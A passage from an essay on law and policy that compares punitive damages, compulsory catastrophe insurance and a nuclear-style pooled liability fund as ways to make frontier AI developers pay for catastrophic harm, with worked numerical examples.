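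Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the true chance of catastrophe were 0.01%, the right award would be $1.8 billion. If it were 1%, the award would be $180 billion, more than the developer has. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by much more than this factor of 100.

An $18 billion penalty would also give developers a powerful reason to hide near misses, and much of what the public knows about the break-ins of 2026 came from the developers themselves. The penalty could reward the wrong precautions too. A measure that halved the number of break-ins without affecting the chance of catastrophe would save the developer about $450 million but society only $250,000. To avoid this, Weil would reserve the largest awards for cases where preventing the small harm would also help prevent the large one. That is the right principle, but a jury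 would find it very hard to apply. A catastrophe might also happen without an earlier near miss to punish.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require developers to insure against catastrophic harm. If the developer with $100 billion also had to buy a $100 billion policy, and the insurer took the precaution into account, the premium would fall by $50 million. The developer also saves $50 million on its own account, so the precaution would now be worth $100 million to it, twice as much as before, but the developer would still not spend $200 million.

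Closing the gap would take a $900 billion policy. The broker Aon put the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at $715 billion at the end of 2024, and they also need that money for hurricanes and earthquakes. A strict insurance requirement might therefore stop development. Weil has argued that if nobody will insure an activity at a price its developer can afford, the activity may not be worth its risk. But insurers also refuse risks simply because they don't understand them.

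Trout offers the most detailed case for compulsory insurance. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though it did not fund the research. He starts from the premise that insurance can make accidents more or less likely. An insured company has less reason to be careful, but its insurer gains a reason to prevent losses, and can inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices, or refuse to cover them. Insurance reduces harm only when the insurer prevents more harm than the company's reduced care causes.

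Trout expects the second effect to be strongest where companies' own incentives were weakest. For ordinary product failures, customers already punish a careless company, so an insurer adds little. Companies have less incentive to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because the developer may lack the assets to pay damages, competition pushes it to release quickly, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Safety research also benefits rivals that didn't pay for it. If a $200 million research project would save each of five developers $50 million, none of them would fund it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $250 million.

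Insurers don't always regulate well. Critics have documented cases of insurers setting prices too low to win customers, rewarding box-ticking, or encouraging companies to hide information. Trout therefore proposes a narrow insurance requirement, limited to catastrophic risks, and rejects a broad one that any insurer could satisfy with a small policy. The narrow requirement would encourage a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would not let a developer use a "pure captive", an insurer owned by that developer alone, because the risk would never leave the company. To show that insurers can price rare disasters, he examines cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism.

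A single insurer has no competitors to undercut its safety standards, but without competition it could also charge unfair prices. The companies that a mutual is supposed to discipline also own it, and they might agree to be lenient with one another. Trout argues that they have a reason not to, because each would have to help pay for the others' disasters.

Insurers might also lobby against liability, as they did during the American tort reform campaigns. Trout addresses this objection and counts lobbying for stricter regulation among the ways insurers reduce losses. Insurers have sometimes fought for stricter rules. In the early 1980s State Farm, a car insurer, went to court to stop the Reagan administration from scrapping a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, and won in the Supreme Court in 1983. Insurers also need some liability to exist, because nobody buys cover against suits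 that can't succeed.

This only partly answers the worry. An insurer saves money if accidents become rarer, but also if victims find it harder to sue, and persuading a legislature may cost less than making a model safe. The danger would be greater with a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, because they would gain from liability limits both as developers and as insurers. A law could reduce this danger by fixing the required cover and victims' rights together, so that neither could change without a new vote.

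### A pooled fund

Another way to raise the money could be a pool like the nuclear industry's, in which every reactor owner helps pay for a large accident. Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes something similar for AI, with the other leading developers covering what a bankrupt one can't pay.

Suppose ten developers each owe up to $50 billion for a disaster at any of the others, and one with $100 billion causes the $1 trillion loss. The victims would collect $550 billion instead of $100 billion. The precaution would still be worth only $50 million to the developer responsible, but it would save the other nine a total of $225 million. The group would therefore want the developer to spend the $200 million, and might be willing to contribute.

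After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and rate one another's plants. Their mutual insurer requires plant owners to belong to it. The utilities acted partly out of fear that another accident anywhere would bring stricter rules for everyone. AI developers have a similar interest in their industry's reputation.

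But AI developers are less likely to cooperate than American utilities were. The utilities mostly had local monopolies and little to lose by sharing safety methods, while AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their research. A joint decision to hold back a dangerous model could also lead to antitrust claims, as the 2026 slowdown did. A careful company might object to paying $50 billion for a reckless rival's mistake, and a start-up couldn't pay it. Foreign developers and anonymous publishers of open-weight models would stay outside the pool unless the law could reach them.

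In return, AI developers would probably ask for a limit on their total liability, since reactor owners accepted their pool as part of a law that included one. In this example, a limit of $550 billion would not reduce the amount that victims of the $1 trillion disaster could collect, but a limit of $50 billion would leave them worse off than if they had sued the one developer that caused it.
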